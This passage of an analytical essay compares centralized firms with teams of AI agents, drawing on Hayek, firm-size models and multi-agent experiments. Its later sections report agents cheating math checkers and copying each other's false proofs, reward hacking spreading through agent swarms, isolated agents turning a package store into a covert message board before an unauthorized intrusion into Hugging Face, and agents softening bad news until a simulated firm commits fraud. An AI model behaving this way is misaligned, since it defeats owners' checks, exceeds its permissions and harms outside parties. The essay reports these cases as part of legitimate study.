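The main objection the essay considers is that companies could train experts' judgment into a model's weights using the experts' feedback. It replies that trained weights stay fixed while local facts change, so training suits the stable parts of a profession and someone still has to supply the rest. That seems right for this month's negotiating position. It is less clear for the old contracts, since a capable AI agent could notice that the terms changed after the third year and ask the lawyer why, which would take a few minutes of her time. The essay predicts that by 2029 AI will have concentrated cloud computing and model training in fewer firms, while smaller specialists beat larger firms at applying AI. Klein and Wieczorek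 (2026), in *The Headless Firm*, also expect smaller firms where knowledge goes out of date quickly, though they founded a company that builds software for this kind of business.

### Staff who keep quiet or stop learning

The lawyer may have reasons not to answer. If headquarters wants her judgment so that it can do without her, she would be unwise to share all of it. An engineer in Team A who knows a trick that saves 20 servers might also keep it to herself if headquarters would respond by cutting the team's quota.

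*Hivemind* (2026), a proposal for sharing employees' know-how through AI, compares storing all of that knowledge on one company server with leaving it spread among the employees. A central server keeps the knowledge available when people are asleep or have left. But writing things down for it takes effort, and earlier research found that trust affects how much this effort discourages people. The proposal also cites a study in which employees shared more when their employer monitored them to help them develop, while monitoring meant to deter them made no clear difference. The proposal includes only a prototype, so it doesn't show which design would work better in a company.

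Even willing employees may have less to share over time. The MIT Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026) summarizes a model by Daron Acemoglu, Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar in which people add to everyone's general knowledge as they learn about their own circumstances. When AI agents do the work for them, they have less reason to learn, so general knowledge shrinks and, in the worst case, gradually disappears.

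The model describes a whole society, but a company could have the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose a café chain records everything its managers know this year and then replaces them with cheaper staff who follow instructions. The records will be useful until the neighbourhoods change. By then the chain may employ nobody who has been paying attention to them, and its sales figures will show that customers are leaving but not why.

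### Rare cases, delay and law

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect some decisions to stay local. People on the spot can read a customer's face, and AI that learns from past data can fail where there is little or no data. Radiologists, for instance, may keep an advantage in diagnosing rare conditions.

However, headquarters sometimes has the advantage in rare cases, as the specialists do in Garicano's model. If an oven fault happens once in ten years at each café, a chain of 1,000 cafés will see about 100 cases a year, enough to train an AI. Local staff have the advantage in cases that are rare everywhere, such as a festival that will close a street for the first time.

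Delay can also keep decisions local, even if AI makes all of them. Financial firms put trading programs next to the exchange because milliseconds matter, and a rover on Mars can't wait for instructions from Earth. Few business decisions are this urgent, but a report's usefulness depends on its age relative to how long conditions last, as Moeller and Krishnamachari's calculation showed. If AI lets headquarters read reports twice as fast but also makes competitors react twice as fast, headquarters will be as far behind as before. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig concede that local decisions may be better in turbulent periods, as Aghion, Bloom and colleagues found in the 2008 recession.

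Law and public opinion impose other limits. Privacy rules can stop a company from pooling its data, competition authorities can block a merger, and licensing rules may require a human doctor or pilot. People may also want a human judge even if an AI would be more accurate. Requiring a human does not necessarily keep a decision local, though, since a licensed doctor could work at headquarters.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect these exceptions to cover less and less of the economy as AI improves. This is plausible for rare cases and for reading faces, where better AI helps directly. But laws could become stricter as AI becomes more powerful, so the legal exceptions may not shrink.

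### A company of copies

So far, AI has served a headquarters that still employs people, but the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), imagines a company in which AI does every job. He calls its central AI "mega-Sundar", after Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Copies of it would replace Google's 30,000 middle managers, decide each product's strategy and review every change to the code. Each copy would learn from its own work, and the central AI would absorb what they all learned.

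Such a company would have a new way to share tacit knowledge. A skilled human engineer can't write down everything she knows, but the company could copy a skilled AI engineer a thousand times without anyone putting its skill into words. Dwarkesh also expects the copies to have no aims apart from the company's, which would remove the agency problem among them.

Copying an AI doesn't by itself solve the problem of local knowledge, because the other copies don't yet have what one copy learned this morning. Suppose 100,000 copies each write 200 pages of notes a day, or 20 million pages in all, and the central AI can read 2,000 pages at once. Other copies would have to condense the notes first. If each turned 2,000 pages into 20, two rounds would reduce the total to 2,000 pages. The central AI would then read one page for every 10,000 the copies wrote. A fact that mattered in one office could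 easily disappear, as such facts do in the statistics Hayek distrusted.

Dwarkesh expects future AI to avoid much of this loss by sharing its internal states directly or by changing the central model's weights. He admits in a footnote that having to put things into words might be useful, because it forces a model to work out what matters. He gives his whole picture a 25 per cent chance of being roughly right.

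He doesn't think good internal communication would be enough. Any company needs an outside measure of whether its plans are working, which in a market economy is profit and loss. A company that grows too large may keep getting better at pursuing a plan that customers don't want. Profit is also an imprecise guide, since one annual figure can't show which of a million decisions was wrong. And if the company replaces its suppliers with more copies of its own AI, as he suggests it might, it will lose the outside prices that Rothbard and Klein thought large firms needed.

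The agency problem would also remain at the top, because the central AI would have all the information about the company while shareholders would have no more than they do now. A company like this would depend more than any existing one on Jensen and Meckling's assumption that the chief executive wants what is best for the firm.

### How large a firm of AIs could grow

If copies work together well, such a company might have no natural limit on its size. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, build a model of when this would happen. They distinguish competence, which is how well workers do their tasks, from coordination, which is how well they work with one another. In their main example, output per worker in a firm of m workers is

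L × e^(φm/(1 + m)) × (1 + m)^c ÷ (1 + m),

where L is competence, c is coordination and φ is 7/4. The second factor is the gain from dividing up the work, which soon levels off. The third is the gain from building on colleagues' work, and the last is the loss from spreading attention over more people. When c is below 1, that loss eventually wins. Output per worker is highest when

m = 1.75/(1 − c) − 1.

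If c is 0.75, the best size is 1.75/0.25 − 1 = 6 workers. If c is 0.95, it is 34. Competence does not appear in the formula, so making every worker twice as competent doubles output without changing the best size.

| Coordination | Best size | Output per worker, competence 5 | Output per worker, competence 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6 | 13.8 | 27.6 |
| 0.95 | 34 | 22.9 | 45.8 |
| 0.99 | 174 | 27.1 | 54.1 |

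Above 1, larger firms always produce more per worker. In a very large market, one giant AI firm would then supply almost everything. In a smaller market, firms would run out of customers first. If coordination kept improving, firms could shrink again, because fewer AI agents could supply everyone. Imas and colleagues stress that these are scenarios, not forecasts, and that regulation, competition among AI providers and limited capacity would probably prevent a single giant firm.

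They say AI might pass the threshold when people cannot, because copies of a model can share their complete working notes and all pursue the same goal. But existing teams of AI agents still coordinate too poorly to come close.

The model also shows what a firm could lose by replacing varied people with identical copies. Suppose coders score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, while writers score the reverse. The weaker skill lowers each worker's overall competence to 1.8. A team with equal numbers of both averages 5 in each skill and has a competence of 5. An AI that scores 3 in both skills would be more competent than any of these people alone, but a firm of its copies would still have a competence of 3. Hayek's dispersed knowledge is valuable for a similar reason, because people who know different things can do more together than people who all know the same things.

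People who are poor at the tasks can still be valuable if they coordinate well. Someone who scores 1 at both coding and writing but 0.97 at coordination raises a team's best size from six to seven and earns more than three times what they could earn alone. Todd, the boss in Foss and Foss's example, was useful in much the same way.

The coordination number combines several obstacles, including limited attention, tacit knowledge and conflicting aims. The model includes no mechanism by which AI would overcome any of them. It also doesn't specify who makes decisions inside a firm, so even a giant AI firm might leave most decisions to the copies nearest the work.

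Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict larger firms in the long run. Imas and colleagues would expect smaller firms for now, because they think current AI has improved much more in competence than in coordination. In early data they cite, start-ups built around AI have flatter hierarchies and employ 25 per cent fewer people than similar start-ups. But employee counts leave out AI agents. A start-up with 15 employees and 200 agents might be small by headcount but large if its agents are included, so Imas and colleagues recommend that researchers count both.

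## Experiments with teams of AI agents

Imas and colleagues had to assume a value for how well AI agents coordinate. Experimenters can measure it by giving the same task to one agent and to a team. Such experiments also test Hayek's argument more cleanly than a human firm can, because copies of one model start with the same general knowledge, and an experimenter can give them all one goal, which removes much of the usual agency problem.

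But each copy sees only the files it has opened, the searches it has run and the messages it has received. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which agents' understanding of their situation overlapped by only 34 per cent after ten interactions. Even when an agent hands over its complete notes, reading them uses up some of the other agent's limited capacity. The remaining problem is close to a pure case of dispersed knowledge.

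The test is imperfect because agents may not pursue the goal they are given. If the members of a team are all pursuing a high score, they may agree to cheat, which puts the whole team in conflict with its owner.

### One agent or a team

Kim and colleagues compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In an independent team, each agent works alone, and the system joins their answers without comparing them. In a central team, a coordinating agent splits up the task, assigns the parts and checks the results, and the workers don't talk to each other. In a decentralized team, the agents have no coordinator and debate until they agree. A hybrid team has a coordinator but also lets workers message each other.

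The researchers tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the strongest of which were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They used the same instructions and tools throughout, and gave each team no more total computing than a single agent got. The table shows the average percentage of tasks that each arrangement completed.

| Task | Single agent | Independent | Central | Decentralized |
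|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysing companies' finances | 35 | 55 | 63 | 61 |
| Office work with 16 software tools | 63 | 56 | 62 | 66 |
| Finding facts across many websites | 32 | 21 | 32 | 35 |
| Repairing software | 52 | 44 | 51 | 49 |
| Making objects in the game Minecraft | 57 | 17 | 28 | 33 |

On a further set of command-line tasks, single agents completed 34 per cent and central teams 28 per cent. Across all the tasks, teams did almost exactly as well as single agents on average, but that average includes a gain of 81 per cent on finance and a loss of 70 per cent on Minecraft.

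Finance questions are easy to divide among agents. One agent can read a company's official filings while another looks for news about regulation and a third studies the effect on operations. A single agent had to do these tasks one after another and often ran out of room before it had looked widely enough.

A single agent can make a wall in Minecraft in three steps: look up the recipe, move six blocks into place and craft. A centrally coordinated team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. The recipe is quick to look up and every agent can see the inventory, so the knowledge was dispersed only because the team divided the work. The agents then had to exchange messages to put that knowledge back together.

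Those messages used up a large share of the budget because it was small, averaging 4,800 tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. A single agent used them over about seven turns, or 670 tokens a turn. A central team took 28 turns, which left about 170 tokens for each. With a larger budget, the teams might have lost less.

Kim and colleagues mainly conclude that adding agents tends to hurt performance once a single agent can do more than about 45 per cent of a task. This rule held in 15 of 16 cases on software repairs and command-line work, but each test had only 20 problems, so many of those results are uncertain by about 20 percentage points. The statistical support is also weaker than the paper implies. The estimate for the threshold failed the strictest check, and the estimate that passed shows only that teams do better on tasks that single agents also do better on.

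Adding agents soon stopped improving performance. Performance peaked at seven agents with Gemini 2.0 Flash, and decentralized teams peaked earlier with the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. Kim and colleagues' formula gives 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten, so the number of turns grows faster than the team, as one would expect from Brooks's count of links between team members.

### How mistakes spread

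The study's most quoted figures are that errors multiplied 17.2 times in independent teams, 7.8 times in decentralized ones and 4.4 times in central ones. These figures come from an analysis of the text the agents produced, and estimate the extra work that coordination failures caused, not the number of wrong answers. On average, single agents failed 53 per cent of the time, central teams 54 per cent and independent teams 63 per cent, so independent teams failed about 1.2 times as often as single agents. Once Kim and colleagues allowed for other differences between the teams, the multiplication of errors had no clear effect of its own on success.

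Earlier in 2025, in *Why do multi-agent LLM systems fail?*, Mert Cemri, Melissa Pan and colleagues identified 14 ways for a team of agents to fail. These fall into three groups: nobody specified the task or the roles properly, the agents misunderstood one another, or nobody checked the result. According to Imas and colleagues, the teams failed at between 41 and 87 per cent of tasks. That range doesn't measure how much harm teamwork did, because a single agent might have failed at many of the same tasks.

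Simulated companies give a clearer example of knowledge failing to reach the right agent. On the Public Service Podcast (*Rohit Krishnan*), Krishnan, a technology executive who experiments with agents, describes small firms in which each agent does one job, such as finance or engineering. The agents receive a wrong fact on the first day and a correction on the fifth. They update their own records but don't tell each other, and the firm commits fraud although no agent intended to. Krishnan attributes this to agents treating the wider problem as somebody else's job and toning down bad news when they pass it on.

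The correction could have been put into words, and nobody gained by hiding it. Human firms have the same gap in their rules, but Krishnan thinks people fill it by doing things outside their job descriptions. He guesses that those descriptions cover perhaps 30 per cent of what people do. A firm of agents would need to write down the missing rule, for example that whoever corrects a figure must tell everyone who has used it.

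### More agents or more time

The models in these experiments are now more than a year old, and developers have since built far larger teams of agents. Patel (2026) interviewed Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who works on them. Brown favors teams mostly for their speed. A model gives better answers the longer it thinks, but three years is too long to wait for an answer. Several agents can think in parallel, which is faster but less efficient because no single agent has all the context.

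In the essay *Swarm scaling* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord tried to measure the loss. According to a summary by Imas and colleagues, adding agents brings roughly half the gain of letting one agent reason for longer. For example, if extra thinking would raise a single agent's score by 10 points, using the same effort on more agents would raise the score by about 5. A company in no hurry should then let one agent keep reasoning, but a company with a deadline might be willing to pay double for a faster result.

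Parallel work can also save memory. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* gives the example of a task with five separate parts. An agent that does them in order still has its notes on the first four in memory when it reaches the fifth. If each part takes 10,000 tokens, that agent needs 50,000 tokens of memory by the end, whereas five agents working in parallel would need 10,000 each. Hayek did not consider this advantage of knowing less, which exists only when the fifth part doesn't depend on the other four.

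When the parts of a task depend on one another, someone has to decide how to divide them. *Danus* (2026) describes a system for proving theorems in which a main agent directs several workers. Its predecessor followed one line of reasoning at a time. Just adding workers failed because they all edited the same draft of the proof and undid each other's progress. The designers then split the proof into separate facts, each small enough for one worker to handle alone, and had the main agent assign the workers different approaches.

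In one run, seven workers established 3,157 verified facts in five days, of which the final theorem needed 664. The rest were mostly by-products of searching widely. This division of work is much like Parnas's modules, since a worker can rely on a verified fact without reading how another worker proved it. *Danus* also reports that more workers helped when a route to the proof existed and only had to be found, but that they kept repeating themselves without progress when the problem needed an idea that no single attempt would produce.

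### Ten thousand agents and one proof

In September 2026 OpenAI used about 10,000 agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The agents proved that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds in a finite time. Judging by Kim and colleagues' experiments, messages between agents should have overwhelmed a team this size.

People chose the goal and the budget. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), OpenAI's effort began on 1 September, when researchers who had heard rumours that someone had solved two of the prize problems set a new internal model to work on the rest. The effort cost millions of dollars. Smithsonian Magazine's *AI May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* reports that the agents then worked largely on their own for 88 hours. They tried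 different approaches, exchanged interim findings and used Codex to consolidate the promising ones, according to MENA Startup Digest's *OpenAI Says AI System Solved Navier-Stokes Problem After 88 Hours*. Leiphone's *OpenAI 攻克千禧难题？* describes a cycle of constructing, correcting and verifying.

The 10,000 agents seem to have worked mostly alone. Together they produced 130 billion tokens and 2.7 million messages, an average of 13 million tokens and 270 messages each. If all the messages passed between agents, each agent sent about three an hour, or one for every 48,000 tokens it produced. The agents form about 50 million pairs, so most pairs can't have exchanged a direct message.

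Imas and colleagues report that Brown attributed less than 10 per cent of recent breakthroughs to coordination between agents and the rest to what a single agent can do over a long task. A Chinese account of the interview, *OpenAI推理之父最新访谈！数学只是多智能体时代的开胃菜* (程, 2026), applies a similar figure, at most 10 per cent, to the Navier–Stokes proof itself. Brown works on teams of agents, so he has little reason to understate what they contribute. But he also told Patel that there is not yet good science on teams this large, and the percentage is hard to interpret because the proof may have needed both a very capable agent and a finding from another agent, in which case removing either would have prevented it.

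Thousands of agents can help without coordinating. If each has a 1 in 5,000 chance of finding a proof alone, the chance that at least one of 10,000 succeeds is 86 per cent. Sharing matters when it is unlikely that any agent will find everything alone. If a proof needs three ideas, and each agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding any one of them, the chance that some agent in the same group finds all three is about 1 in 100,000. But it is almost certain that each idea will be found by at least one agent, so agents that share their ideas will almost certainly have the whole proof. Hayek's dispersed knowledge resembles this second case, while Brown's remarks suggest that OpenAI's success was closer to the first.

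Agents may also have little practice at pooling information. According to Imas and colleagues, OpenAI researchers say that training for teamwork easily gets stuck, with agents working independently instead of dividing up the job. One possible reason is that an agent that relies on other agents does badly until they have learned to be useful.

OpenAI's success is compatible with the findings of Kim and colleagues, who held total computing fixed and asked how best to divide it. OpenAI was short of time but could keep buying computing. One agent working at the same speed would have needed about a century to produce 130 billion tokens. Each of OpenAI's agents also had some 2,700 times as many tokens as a whole team in the earlier experiments, so even a long message used only a small share of its tokens.

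### When agents share a cheat

Sharing can also spread things that a team's owner doesn't want its agents to learn. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, describes how Google DeepMind set 100 agents to work on 71 mathematical problems and told them not to cheat. The agents could post on a public board, send private messages and use a library that received the source file of every successful submission. The newsletter's headline calls them "cheating math agents". A false proof that got past the checker would enter the library, where the other 99 agents could copy its method.

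*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Sumer Vaid, November 2026) reports 17 experiments on how cheating spreads, using six leading models and about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated when working alone, 94 per cent cheated after seeing a teammate cheat and get away with it, and they went on to cheat at new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest.

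In one sense the agents would be using local knowledge very well, since what one learned about its own circumstances would quickly reach the rest. The harm would come from their goals. Better communication makes a team more effective at pursuing whatever goals its members have, so it helps the owner only if those goals are the right ones.

If a coordinator rejects a cheat in front of the whole team, the other agents still see how to do it and may copy it. Checking work before the others see it would be safer, but it would also slow the sharing of good ideas.

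Keeping agents apart is not always possible either. Imas and colleagues describe a cybersecurity test in July 2026 in which about 1,200 agents were supposed to be isolated from one another. The agents found a shared store of software packages and turned it into a message board, where they exchanged 70,000 messages and came to share false beliefs about how they would be graded. About 700 of them then took part in an unauthorized intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Their main problem was evidently not poor coordination. Because copies of a model tend to find the same mistake convincing, they may also be less likely than 1,200 people to challenge a false belief.

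### Agents that bid for work

Krishnan doubts that a main agent can direct a very large team, because it must catch every worker agent's mistakes without being overwhelmed by them. He would prefer a market in which agents bid for the tasks they can do best. The main agent would then not have to know what each agent is good at, but each agent would have to know its own strengths.

Suppose a software repair is worth $10 to a company if it works. Agent A has an 80 per cent chance of success and costs $2 to run, for an expected gain of $6. Agent B has a 40 per cent chance and costs $1, for an expected gain of $3. If B honestly but wrongly estimates its chance at 90 per cent, it will seem to offer $8, and the company will choose it and gain $3 less on average than it would have with A.

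*MarketBench* (2026) tests for this weakness by showing six models 93 real software problems. Before each attempt, a model estimates its chance of success and the number of tokens it will need. Krishnan, who has studied the question with Andrey Fradkin, calls models "absolutely terrible" at judging their own abilities. One reason, he says, is that their training data describe models from six months or a year earlier.

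People can be overconfident too, but Google's engineering teams learned to bid within three auctions, and the worst traders in Ford's prediction market stopped trading. An agent that starts each task with no memory of earlier ones can't learn from a bad bid. Headquarters could keep a record of the results and discount B's estimates after it failed at 60 jobs out of 100. But headquarters would then have better information about the agents' abilities than the agents have, and might as well assign the work itself.

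*Diagon* (2026) sets up a market in which agents receive tasks but may not do their own. They must post each task with a reward, and other agents submit a sealed price and a short proposal. Banning agents from doing their own tasks guarantees plenty of trade, which makes it easy to study who gets the work and the money. But it also removes the choice that interested Coase, whether to use a market at all, so the experiment can't show when using a market works better than doing the task oneself.

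Krishnan found one advantage in having several bidders. When a model failed at a task, giving the task to a different model worked better than letting the first one try again, even if the first was given information about its failure. Suppose two models can each solve 60 per cent of tasks. If a second attempt by the same model solves a tenth of the tasks it failed, the total rises to 64 per cent. If the other model solves three tenths of them, the total rises to 72 per cent. A coordinator could make the same switch without prices, so this is evidence for variety more than for markets. Experiments with copies of one model miss this advantage because identical agents have the same gaps in knowledge.

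### What the coordinator added

Financial analysis was the only task Kim and colleagues tried in which a coordinator clearly did better than both a single agent and a team of equals. Single agents completed 35 per cent of the work, independent agents who never communicated 55 per cent, agents who debated 61 per cent, and agents with a coordinator 63 per cent. Little of the improvement was therefore due to the coordinator, since about 20 of the 28 points gained over a single agent came from looking in several places at once.

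The table shows how often the agents made each kind of mistake, in per cent. The kinds of mistake give some idea of what communication added.

| Mistake | Single agent | Independent | Central | Decentralized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving out something already established | 16–25 | 24 | 8 | 11 |
| Contradicting itself | 12–19 | 17 | 9 | 12 |
| Letting small numerical errors build up | 21–24 | 23 | 18 | 18 |
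| Misunderstanding another agent | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

Omissions fell the most, which suggests that the coordinator helped mainly by bringing together facts that different agents held. Checking probably explains the smaller drop in contradictions and numerical errors. Agents who debated did nearly as well on both, so the answers have to be compared, but not necessarily by a coordinator. Agents in hybrid teams, which had both a coordinator and debate, misunderstood each other 12 per cent of the time.

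On the web-search task, Kim and colleagues found that central teams did better with strong workers and a weak coordinator than with weak workers and a strong coordinator. This held for all three developers' models. The result suggests that the coordinator's judgment is not the main benefit of a central team, and so that a company need not put its best model in that role. It is weaker evidence about work where a coordinator helps more, because central teams did no better than single agents on this task.

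In these experiments, interdependence was mostly a reason to use one agent instead of a team. In the formal models of firms, strong interdependence was a reason to let headquarters decide, but the separate units were already given. The Minecraft tasks had no such units until the experimenters created them, and one agent that kept the whole job did twice as well as a team with a coordinator. A human firm often can't give the whole job to one person because it is too big. As agents become able to handle longer tasks, more jobs will fit into a single agent's history, and fewer will need a coordinator or a market.

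How much checking a coordinator must do also depends on the work. A computer can check a finished proof, so OpenAI needed only one of its 10,000 agents to succeed. Krishnan says that after 20 years of using lawyers, he still can't tell whether their advice is good. He would find it harder to judge legal opinions from 10,000 agents than from one.

None of these experiments separates the coordinator's jobs, but the software company could do so by testing three substitutes, one at a time, on a team of agents without a coordinator. It could let every agent search the others' notes, give each agent sole charge of one part of the code, or have an automatic test reject faulty changes. If searchable notes made the team perform as well as a coordinated one, the coordinator had mainly been supplying missing knowledge. If sole charge did, the coordinator had mainly been keeping the agents from interfering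 with each other's work. If the automatic test did, the coordinator had mainly been catching their mistakes.
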